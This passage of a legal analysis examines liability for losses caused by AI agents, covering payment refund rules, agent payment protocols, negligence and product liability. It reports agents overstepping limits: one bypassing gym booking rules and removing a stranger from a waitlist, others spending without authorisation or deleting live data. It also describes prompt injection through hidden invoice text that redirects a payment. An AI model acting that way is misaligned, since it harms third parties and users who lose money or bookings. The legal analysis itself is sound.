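The hidden-text version probably ends the same way. Article 4A lets a customer avoid an unauthorised order by proving that the order did not come, even indirectly, from anyone entrusted with the customer's payments or anyone who got into the customer's payment systems. This protects a customer when the security failure happened elsewhere, such as at the bank, but here the order came from software that the client's own accountant had put in charge of payments. It would not necessarily help if the order named the real supplier but gave the fraudster's account number, because banks can usually rely on the number unless they know that it doesn't match the name.

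The client is better protected if it gave the bank written restrictions in advance, such as a ban on payments above $50,000 to new payees. A bank that ignores such a restriction generally cannot rely on the security procedure to make the order binding.

The client can also pursue the recipient. A payer can normally recover money paid by mistake, so the company that received $400,000 it was not owed should have to return it. Recovery may be slow. In 2020 Citibank mistakenly sent almost $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, and the bank needed two years and an appeal to establish its right to the roughly $500 million that some of them had kept. The right to recover is worth very little against a fraudster who has emptied the account.

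### European and British payment rules

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which member states have written into national law, liability also depends on whether the payer authorised the payment. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer did not consent, the bank must refund the money by the end of the next business day, unless it reasonably suspects the payer of fraud. The payer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. A payer whose card or credentials were lost, stolen or misused bears up to €50 of the loss, but one who was grossly negligent with them can bear all of it.

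The directive is more favourable to the customer than Article 4A on proof. The bank must show that the payment was authenticated, and its record that someone used the right credentials does not necessarily prove that the payer authorised it. A consumer whose agent followed a fraudster's hidden text could argue that they never consented to that payment. The bank could reply that the consumer agreed to let the agent give consent, or that handing a login to an agent was gross negligence, though neither reply is obviously right. The consumer's argument is much weaker if the agent simply made a mistake.

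EU law also generally requires strong customer authentication for online payments, meaning at least two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. For most remote payments, the check must be linked to the amount and the payee. A consumer who confirms "€2,000 to this company" on a phone has probably authorised the payment, whatever the agent did earlier. An agent working alone may be unable to complete the check. FBT Gibbons describes agents failing card-authentication checks because they can't receive a text-message code or supply a fingerprint. If the bank lets an unauthorised payment through without requiring strong authentication, the consumer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

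Business customers have less protection, because they can agree with their bank to drop the rules on proof and the €50 limit. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a euro transfer and warn the payer of a mismatch. This check could have stopped the fraudulent version of the $400,000 payment, but businesses can opt out when they submit payments in batches, and an agent might ignore the warning.

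The UK has kept similar rules, with a £35 limit instead of €50. It also gives extra protection to consumers and very small businesses whom fraudsters trick into sending money. Their bank generally has to reimburse them up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving payment firms split the cost equally (Freshfields, 2026). It is unclear whether this protects someone whose agent was tricked. Freshfields warns that payment firms could face significant liability if a similar approach applied to agents, because agents can make payments so quickly and so often.

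The table shows whether each loss would probably fall on the customer or on the bank or merchant. The EU rows assume an equivalent sum in euros.

| Payment | The agent erred | An outsider hijacked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer, $2,000, US bank or debit-card transfer | Consumer | Unsettled: all $2,000 if authorised; if not, usually nothing after a prompt report, or up to $50 or $500 if someone stole the card or code |
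| Consumer, $2,000, US credit card | Consumer, unless the purchase was not accepted or not delivered as agreed; then usually the merchant | Unsettled: at most $50 if unauthorised, and usually nothing under card-network rules |
| Consumer, $2,000 equivalent, EU bank transfer | Consumer | Unsettled: at most €50 if unauthorised, or the full loss after gross negligence |
| Business client, $400,000, US bank transfer | Client | Client, if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure |
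| Business client, $400,000 equivalent, EU bank transfer | Client | Unsettled, and the bank's contract may weaken the client's position |

In both rows involving the accounting firm, the client still has a contract claim against the firm. The consumer may similarly have a claim against the company that provided the agent, but Goodwin considers this the least settled part of the law. The outcome depends on what the user said, how the agent understood it and what records exist.

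### What signed mandates can prove

Card networks and technology companies have started to create those records. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user can sign an "intent mandate" stating what the agent may buy and on what conditions. A "cart mandate" records the particular purchase. The signatures are cryptographic, so later changes to the terms can be detected. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, gives the agent a payment token that works only for one merchant and one total, and keeps the card details away from the model. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies the agent and the consumer to the merchant and rejects payments that exceed the consumer's limits.

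These controls can prevent some losses. A fraudster who hijacks an agent holding a $60 token for a hardware shop cannot use that token to send $2,000 elsewhere. The controls work less well against an attacker who influences the agent before it chooses a shop, because the agent may then obtain a valid token for a bad purchase.

A signed mandate can help or hurt the consumer as evidence. If it allowed purchases up to $500 and the agent spent $2,000, it shows that the agent exceeded its instructions. That helps the consumer against the agent's provider, but much less against the bank, because Regulation E makes the consumer liable even when someone given access exceeds their authority. If the limit was $2,500, the mandate makes an unwanted $2,000 purchase look authorised.

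Card networks' rules deal much more with evidence than with who bears the loss from a disputed payment. Visa's rules have expressly covered agents since at least April 2026, and require providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions and keep records. Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents at that point, although it had agent products. FBT Gibbons notes that card rules distinguish between payments the cardholder takes part in and payments a merchant makes later under an earlier permission. An agent's purchase from a shop the consumer has never used fits neither category. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, the payment processor Worldpay considers the division of losses between merchant, card issuer and agent platform largely unresolved outside straightforward fraud. Following the network's rules may save a provider from the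 network's fines, but does not stop a customer from suing it.

Providers' terms are clearer and mostly favour the provider. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reviewed five investment platforms that offer trading agents and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Robinhood, for example, does not supervise or audit the agents that customers connect, although its support staff can compare an instruction with what the agent did.

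### Cryptocurrency and the $250,000 tip

All of these refund rules rely on a bank or card network between the payer and the recipient. Many cryptocurrency payments have no such intermediary. Coinbase's x402 protocol, for instance, lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. The payment settles instantly, and the protocol has no chargebacks. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but most do so only at the request of a court or the authorities. The Consumer Bankers Association, whose members compete with these systems, warns that an agent looking for lower prices might choose them. The consumer could then lose dispute rights without having chosen the payment method.

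In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde caused such a loss without any attacker involved. Its creator, Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, had given it a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to make no mistakes. Strangers then created a token named after it and gave it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and giving them to people who begged from it on X.

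Pash, writing as pashpashpash, gives the first-hand account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and had the agent read its old conversations. This restored its habit of tipping strangers, but not the information that it already held 52 million tokens. When someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and only then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it.

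The size of the loss is uncertain. The agent put it at about a quarter of a million dollars and Pash at about $450,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* valued the tokens at $441,000, but reported that the recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. Multiplying the market price by the number of tokens probably overstates what Pash could have obtained, because selling so many at once would push the price down. A court assessing damages would face the same valuation problem.

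Pash had set up the agent, run it and funded its wallet, so the recipient was the only obvious person for him to sue. The law on mistaken payments may apply to cryptocurrency too, but he would have had to find the person behind an X account and then recover the proceeds. If the wallet had belonged to a customer, the customer would have needed a claim against Pash in contract or negligence. A transfer limit enforced by the wallet would have prevented the loss.

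### What the AI AGENT Act leaves open

Senator Mark Warner's bill on consumer agents, S. 5051, would not change who bears these losses. He introduced it on 21 July 2026, after publishing a discussion draft in June. That draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would give users of very large online platforms the right to let a registered agent act for them. The agent would have to act with the care of an "ordinarily prudent person", follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and keep records that the user can see. No contract could waive these duties.

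An agent that sent $2,000 to the wrong recipient might well have breached the draft's requirements, but the draft gives the consumer no right to sue. The FTC would enforce those requirements, and the draft attributes an agent's violations to its provider only where there is a "pattern or practice" of them, so one expensive mistake would probably not be enough to hold the provider responsible.

The U.S. Senate bill, as introduced, does not specify how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when a properly identified agent acts without authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It also does not specify when an agent can legally bind its user. The bill's official record does not list the Electronic Fund Transfer Act among the laws the bill cites, so Regulation E's exception for people given access would apparently stay as it is.

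Under the June draft, federal agencies would have to set up a working group on agents that act because of "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The group would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government. Its assignment does not include considering consumers' losses or who should pay when prevention fails.

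## Negligence: when a developer or deployer has been careless

Many victims get no compensation under refund rules or contracts, and their main remaining claim is negligence. A negligence case examines how people and companies trained, tested, connected and supervised the agent. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by not taking reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm that the law compensates. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, sees "no conceptual reason" why these rules cannot apply to AI failures. But courts have decided few cases on AI harm, so lawyers mostly argue by analogy.

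### Duty of care

In the United States, people and companies have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. This duty applies to AI developers by default, according to a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, whose findings are reproduced in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024). The duty usually doesn't cover purely financial loss. However, someone who takes on a task for a client, as the accounting firm did, often has a duty to take care not to cause that client financial loss either.

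English courts are more selective, and a duty is harder to establish the further a company is from the harm. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the Taskforce's example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. The tool's builder may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. Builders and deployers may therefore pay for a fault in a model whose developer has protected itself by contract.

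A claimant suing a developer would look for evidence that the developer expected the use in question. A company that advertises its model for paying bills would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable. The best evidence against a deployer is usually the contract, the task the deployer set and the access it gave the agent.

The Taskforce also thinks a builder is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. This seems to penalise diligence, but A&O Shearman argues that withholding updates could be riskier, because a court might find a duty anyway and treat the missing update as a breach.

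### Breach

American juries consider how likely the harm was, how serious it could have been and what precautions were available when deciding whether a defendant took reasonable care (Abungu 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). A confirmation step takes an employee perhaps a minute, so a firm would struggle more to justify omitting it before a $400,000 payment than before a $20 one.

According to the RAND report, if most companies in an industry take a precaution, courts usually treat a company's failure to take it as strong evidence of negligence. Its examples include testing models for dangerous capabilities, training them to avoid unsafe behaviour and monitoring how customers use them. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that claimants would probably have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Carelessness is harder to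 prove while norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging.

The Taskforce considers that professionals who use AI are likely to be negligent if they fail to investigate a new or untested system, or do not oversee its output at all. A court may also ask whether it was reasonable to use AI for the task in the first place, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. Professionals could also be negligent for not using AI. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the Taskforce's example of an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could review.

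In the invoice case, a claimant might look for the following evidence.

| Precaution | Against the developer or application builder | Against the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test results that revealed the error before release, or no tests of the task the company advertised | No trial on the firm's own invoices |
| Permissions | A payment tool that offers no way to limit amounts or payees | Access to the whole account, with the spending limit left blank |
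| Approval steps | Default settings that let money leave without confirmation | Staff who switched confirmation off or approved payments unread |
| Monitoring | Complaints from other customers about the same error, and no fix | Alerts and records that nobody checked |
| Warnings | Marketing that promised reliability, or a manual silent about known errors | A warning in the manual that the firm ignored |

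Deployers are often easier to sue, because a jury doesn't need to know how a language model works to understand that a deployer left the spending limit blank. Evidence against developers is mostly in their own files. Enyo Law advises parties to preserve audit logs, testing documents and model cards (developers' descriptions of what their models can and cannot do) early.

### Inferring carelessness from the event

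Lior (2024) observes in *Holding AI Accountable* that companies often claim they cannot know how their AI reached a harmful decision. A claimant may not need to know this to establish fault. Lior told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from the event alone, without seeing the underlying data.

Courts have long allowed an inference of carelessness from the accident itself, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle*, an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a shop's upper floor onto a man in the street. He did not have to show what had gone wrong inside. The doctrine applies only when the accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

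Cases involving agents often fail both requirements for inferring carelessness from the accident itself. Even a well-tested model sometimes misreads an invoice, so one wrong payment is weak evidence of carelessness. Control is also divided between the developer, the builder and the deployer. The inference is stronger if one company built and ran the agent and the failure was gross, such as transferring a customer's entire balance to an account that appeared on no invoice.

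In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes a broader rule, adapted from product liability. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or deliberate wrong, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could go before a jury without further proof of breach, though the jury could still find for the developer. Courts have not adopted this rule for negligence. It would help with another problem Ramakrishnan describes, which is that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since what they find may be used against them. If a jury can infer carelessness from a model's behaviour, a developer gains less by not investigating its risks.

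The Taskforce's solution is that an English court can draw inferences, or treat the claimant's evidence more generously, if the defendant made the facts uncertain by failing to keep relevant information. A deployer that doesn't log its agent's actions may therefore make its own defence harder.

### Causation

The but-for test is often simple to apply to a deployer. A block on new payees would have stopped the $400,000 payment, whatever went on inside the model.

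It's harder to prove that better training or testing would have prevented a particular error. Suppose the model misreads 2 invoices in 10,000, and a careful developer would have reduced this to 1 in 10,000. The client can then show only a 50% chance that proper care would have prevented its loss, and courts require more than 50%. If a careful developer would have reduced the rate to 1 in 20,000, the chance rises to 75% and the client can succeed.

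Experts might estimate such rates with simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards, which the Taskforce suggests as evidence. They would have to repeat each simulation many times, because an agent may respond differently to the same invoice. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares the problem to medical malpractice, where courts decide cases even though nobody can be sure that a patient would have recovered with better treatment. English law also relaxes the but-for test in some cases with several causes.

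### The gym booking case and foreseeability

A defendant is not liable in negligence for harm that no reasonable person could have foreseen. This is a natural defence for developers and deployers, since agents often do things that nobody planned. Whether it succeeds depends on how specifically the harm had to be foreseeable.

In August 2026 Australia's public broadcaster, ABC, reported on a man named Andrew who had asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to book gym classes for him. According to *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the agent told him minutes later that it had found a way to book several weeks ahead, far beyond the permitted period. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already tested this on the person in first place, a stranger whom it had removed from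 the list. The booking system had no check to stop one customer from cancelling another's reservation. The agent could not undo the removal, according to an alert from the Australian government's cyber-security agency (ASD, 2026).

Accounts differ on the order of events, which affects how much blame Andrew deserves. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent removed the stranger after Andrew asked to move up. ABC reported that the first cancellation came before he asked for anything, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew requested something that no legitimate feature offered, but this argument is much weaker if the agent acted first. On either account, once the agent told Andrew that it could get past the booking limits, he had reason to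 supervise it more closely.

Andrew and the developer both have a good defence if the test is whether they could have predicted this particular act, because hardly anyone would expect a request for a gym class to end with a stranger losing a place. But the general kind of act, an agent breaking a system's rules to get what its user wants, was foreseeable. ASD's guidance had already warned that agents may find shortcuts or loopholes. A developer is more likely than an occasional user to know such guidance, so the same act may be foreseeable to the developer but not to the user.

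Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the Taskforce considers developers or deployers "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on the system's capabilities and limitations, its autonomy, and how closely someone supervised it or should have done. The Taskforce also considered whether an agent's own decision could break the chain of causation, as an independent human decision sometimes can. That would be a poor rule, because the injured person can sue a human who breaks the chain but cannot sue an agent.

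The Taskforce is less confident about highly autonomous agents. Pinsent Masons interprets the Taskforce as saying that a developer is more likely to be liable as autonomy increases. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce concedes courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy without developing the law further. Both can be true, because greater autonomy makes it easier to foresee that something will go wrong but harder to predict what it will be.

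American courts consider foreseeability at up to three points in a case, with different degrees of detail:

- **Duty.** A judge decides whether the defendant had to take care at all, and can end the case before a jury hears it. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability at this point. Most states do, and most of their courts look closely at the particular claimant's injury or risk.
- **Breach.** A jury generally asks only whether the conduct created a foreseeable risk of harm. Abungu gives the example of two equally drunk drivers, one of whom hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. Both were equally careless.
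- **Proximate cause.** The jury asks whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. A claim can still fail because the chain of events was unexpected.

Scholars disagree mainly about where to relax these rules. Gabriel Weil wants courts to take a broad view of proximate cause, holding developers liable if they could anticipate the general risk. Herbosch would require only that a reasonable developer or user could foresee the category of harm. Abungu thinks the duty stage is the most urgent, because a judge who demands too much detail there can stop a good claim early. Abungu wants judges to accept instead that agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse, and argues that developers chose performance over predictability and should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability.

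The fairness argument is persuasive, although Abungu makes it only for personal injury. Taken too far, it would leave little of the foreseeability requirement, because any harm an agent causes is foreseeable if the risk is defined as "an agent may do something harmful". Abungu therefore keeps the detailed questions at the breach and proximate-cause stages. In the gym case, a court could reasonably ask whether someone should have expected an agent to break booking rules to get a place. Nobody would need to have foreseen the particular software flaw, but the risk would still have to be recognisable.

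Past incidents also make later ones more foreseeable. OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly spent a user's money without authorisation (ARI, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, 2025). After that incident and the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, a company will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen an agent making an unwanted payment or deleting live data.

### Damage and shared fault

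The stranger at the gym would almost certainly have no negligence claim, because losing a place on a waitlist is neither an injury nor property damage. The result could be very different in a hospital. Abungu imagines an agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The agent's act is similar, but negligence law plainly covers the family's loss.

A court may also reduce damages if the claimant was careless. In England, it reduces them by the share it considers fair but cannot reject the whole claim for this reason. The Taskforce expects such carelessness more often from commercial users, for example when a business ignores a system's warnings or doesn't step in after the first errors. Most American states also reduce damages, but many reject the claim if the claimant was mostly to blame. A few reject it if the claimant was at fault to any degree. If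 the gym sued, its failure to secure its booking system would count against it.

### When an attacker causes the harm

When an agent is compromised, the attacker's deliberate act does not break the chain of causation if the defendant had a duty to guard against that kind of act. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped while the officers in charge of them were asleep, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the government could be liable because careful supervision should have prevented this. Similarly, under American law, someone else's crime does not end the defendant's liability if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

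On this reasoning, whether the accounting firm was negligent depends heavily on whether prompt injection was a known risk. If nobody had heard of hidden instructions in invoices, the firm could argue that it had no reason to guard against them. But by 2026 the technique was well known, and Shapira and colleagues had described it as a structural feature of these systems. A firm that lets an agent read strangers' invoices and pay money without a separate check leaves an obvious route for fraud.

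The same knowledge may help the developer, because if no known method prevents every injection, a developer that used good defences has not necessarily been careless when one succeeds. Reasonable care then mostly means limiting what a hijacked agent can do, which the builder and the deployer are better placed to arrange. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. Strict liability would avoid the problem by making someone pay even when no one was careless.

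The Taskforce thinks someone who makes or deploys AI is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for them to be liable. According to Freshfields, the Taskforce draws an analogy with a knife manufacturer, which knows that criminals use knives but is not generally liable for stabbings.

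The knife-maker analogy works best when a criminal uses a model as a tool. It works less well for prompt injection, where the fraudster takes over an agent that someone else has trusted with money. A safe with a defective lock is a closer comparison, because the product is partly meant to keep thieves out. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also monitor use and block some attacks, whereas a knife-maker loses control of the knife once it is sold.

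A&O Shearman also doubts the analogy because misuse of AI could do far more serious and widespread harm than misuse of a knife. It cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal refused to throw out a claim against a shipbroker that had sold a ship for scrap, knowing it would probably go to a dangerous shipbreaking yard in Bangladesh. The court thought it arguable that the broker had created a "source of danger". The Taskforce accepts that a developer could be liable on this basis if it released a model it knew to be dangerous and did not put suitable safeguards in place, but expects such cases to be rare.

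American courts may be more willing to hold developers liable. According to the RAND report, most accept liability for carelessly enabling someone else's harmful act if that act was reasonably foreseeable, though some require it to be especially foreseeable. The precautions that leading developers already take would help a claimant, as would public debate about misuse, while the novelty of many AI risks would help the developer.

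### Laws that require intent

Negligence does not depend on intent, but many other laws do. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect agents to become increasingly capable of acts that would be illegal if a human did them. Stanciuc reported Weil's warning that nobody might be liable for such acts.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would have been hard to apply if the gym case had happened in the United States, because the Act requires intent. If the agent broke into the booking system unprompted, Andrew intended only to book a class. The Act lets some victims sue for compensation, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent software design, so a victim could not use it to sue a developer for carelessness alone.

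Weil's warning is too broad if it includes ordinary negligence, because someone whose property an agent damages by hacking can still sue a careless developer or deployer. The gap is widest for harms that the law mainly covers when they are deliberate. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a shop's security agent locks the doors on an innocent customer. In most common-law countries, a person who carelessly causes someone's false imprisonment is not liable for it. The same problem arises if a carelessly trained agent defrauds people.

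In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law should hold AI programs and the people responsible for them to objective standards. Where a rule depends on intent, courts would presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people who design, maintain and use the program would have to take reasonable care to reduce its risks, even where a human wrongdoer would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly. Any stricter duties would still apply, and nobody could lower their duty of care by replacing a person with an AI agent.

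Objective tests of this kind are common. Courts interpret a contract by what a reasonable person would have understood, whatever a party secretly meant. Ayres and Balkin also explain why courts sometimes consider actual intent. American law, for instance, protects people who make honest mistakes about public figures, because fear of being sued might otherwise discourage them from speaking. That reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be intimidated.

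The weakness of this reply is that the companies and users who would pay can be intimidated, and a stricter standard might stop them from offering useful agents. Courts also cannot simply replace "intentionally" in a statute with "unreasonably", especially in a criminal law, so Congress would have to act. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would similarly make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Even under objective standards, a victim would go uncompensated if everyone involved had been careful.

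Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep the requirement of intent but let an agent's behaviour satisfy it. Drawing on experiments in which agents persisted in goals and developed strategies, they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. The court would then attribute the conduct to a person or company. This approach would fit existing statutes better, but a court would have to decide whether persistence amounts to intent, and then whom to hold responsible.

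Ramakrishnan prefers to extend negligence. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a human did it. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners*, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, on the basis that the bank knew or should have known of the risk. Ramakrishnan considers the case against a developer even stronger, because the developer made the agent rather than just hiring it. Extending negligence seems the most practical of the three proposals, since courts could do it without rewriting statutes or deciding what software intends.

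### The $400,000 payment

In version A, where the agent misreads an invoice, the client has a strong negligence claim against the accounting firm. The firm had taken charge of the client's money, and it let a large payment go to an unfamiliar company without any check, even though misreading documents is a well-known type of AI error. The agent's settings and the payment record should prove most of this.

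The claim against the developer is much weaker. The client would have to show that the model made more such errors than a careful developer would have accepted, and that proper care would probably have prevented this one. The application builder is more likely to be liable, particularly if it sold a bill-paying product that by default sent large sums without confirmation.

In version B, where hidden text redirects the payment, the firm would blame the fraudster. That defence should fail, because preventing fraud is one of the main reasons to check a new payee. Causation needs more care than in version A, because an employee who looked only at the invoice would have seen an ordinary bill, and an approval screen showing "pay supplier, $400,000" would not have revealed the fraud. The client should therefore base its claim on the firm's failure to block new payees, or to display the destination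 account for comparison with the invoice.

The builder designed its product to read documents from outsiders and then move money, so it had good reason to expect hidden instructions in them. The developer can more plausibly rely on the Taskforce's view of general-purpose models, unless it ignored a weakness that its competitors had fixed. Both companies would also argue that the client lost only money, which could defeat the claim however careless they were.

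## Product liability and why it rarely covers financial loss

Under product liability, the client would not have to prove that the application builder or the developer was careless, which is the hardest part of a claim against either, and would not need a contract with them. The client would instead have to show that the agent is a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the loss, and that product liability covers that kind of loss. Courts developed this law for exploding bottles and faulty cars, and none of these requirements is well suited to software that moves money. The claim usually fails on the last requirement, because product liability rarely covers financial loss.

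### What counts as a defect

Many American courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts on products liability, a 1998 scholarly summary that distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a crack in one bottle that the others don't have. The manufacturer is liable even if its quality control was excellent. This rarely fits a language model, because every copy contains the same numbers. Its answers vary because the software usually picks each token partly at random, so the copy that misread the client's invoice is identical to the copies that read it correctly. A claim is more plausible if one copy was faulty, for instance because the builder installed a corrupted file. A claimant might also argue that the developer's published rules for the model's behaviour are the real design, so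 that any breach of them is a manufacturing defect. That would make developers liable for a very large share of errors. A court would probably treat the rules as an aim and the trained model as the actual design.

Most claims about AI will therefore concern design. Under the 1998 Restatement's test, which resembles negligence, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Some states have tests that are easier for claimants to meet. In California, a claimant can show either that the product failed to meet ordinary consumers' expectations or that its design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

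A reasonable alternative to a model is hard to identify. If a competitor's model misreads half as many invoices, the developer can reply that it costs more, runs more slowly or makes other mistakes more often. Retraining the original model isn't an obvious alternative either, because training that corrects one behaviour can change others. The claimant's expert would have to test the alternative across many tasks, enough times to distinguish a real improvement from chance.

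An alternative design is much easier to find outside the model. A screen that shows the destination account, or a block on new payees, is cheap and well understood, and an expert can test whether it would have stopped the $400,000 payment. Claimants looking for an alternative design therefore tend to find one in the application builder's product, even if the original mistake came from the developer's model.

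In the PocketOS case, the deletion delay that Railway's dashboard already had is better evidence of a defect than the delay Railway later added to its API. The dashboard delay shows that the company knew of a safer design and could build it. American federal courts generally do not let a claimant use a later improvement to prove a defect, because companies might then hesitate to make improvements.

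Sometimes a claimant doesn't have to show an alternative design. A court may infer a defect from the accident itself, much as it can infer carelessness, if defects ordinarily cause such accidents and nothing else explains this one. The AI LEAD Act, a pending Senate bill, would add a similar inference to federal law, along with liability for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

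The third kind of claim is that the manufacturer failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. Most AI products carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. A court might well find that notice too vague if the manufacturer knew of a specific risk, such as a tendency to follow instructions hidden in documents. The claimant must also show that a proper warning would have changed what happened, which is difficult here because the accounting firm, not the client, would have read it. A warning also does not normally excuse a dangerous design if the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer.

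### Whether AI software is a product

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property sold for use or consumption, and includes other things if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. Software sold on a disk to thousands of customers fits this definition fairly well, but a program written for one customer looks more like a service. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* gives practical reasons why software companies have mostly escaped tort claims. It is hard to say what reasonable care in programming requires, and software companies still disclaim liability in their contracts, although courts long ago stopped makers of physical goods from doing so.

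In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim over an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial. A man released under that system had allegedly murdered the claimant's son. The court held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law because it was neither tangible nor commercially distributed, and because information and recommendations are not products.

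Claims about the design of apps have gone further. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Another federal appeals court decided only that the federal law protecting websites from liability for other people's posts did not block the claim, although Hyperdimensional describes Snap as having been found liable. In 2023, the federal judge handling the mass litigation over social media addiction considered the platforms' features one by one rather than asking whether a whole platform is a product. She treated some features, such as defective parental controls, as products.

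The best-known ruling on generative AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal trial court in Florida. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker, based on the mother's allegation that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

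An agent may fit this reasoning better than a chatbot does. When a chatbot's statements harm someone, the defendant can argue that the claim is really about speech. A bank transfer is much harder to describe as an idea or expression. But a builder that configures an agent for one accounting firm and runs it on the builder's own servers can argue that it provides a service, not a product.

More rulings are likely. OpenAI faces about a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and other alleged harm from ChatGPT, according to Axios. Husch Blackwell's *Emerging Legal Challenges* describes one brought by the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025. They allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, so that the case can survive if the court rejects one theory. Pleading both is sensible if Ryan Calo is right that American courts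 are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they consider AI socially useful.

All of these cases concern death or injury. Even if every American court agreed that agents are products, the client would probably recover nothing under product liability, which rarely covers people who have lost only money.

### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, a claimant generally cannot recover pure economic loss in tort. The $400,000 is a clear example of such loss, because nothing broke and nobody was hurt. The client's bank balance, which is legally a debt the bank owes the client, became smaller.

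Product liability law has a firm rule against recovery for purely financial loss. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' defective turbines for repair costs and lost income. The US Supreme Court rejected the claims, holding that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in negligence or strict liability to stop a product from damaging itself. The case arose under maritime law, but most states have a similar rule. The reasoning is that a buyer can negotiate a warranty or pay less for a product without one, and a tort claim would undo that bargain.

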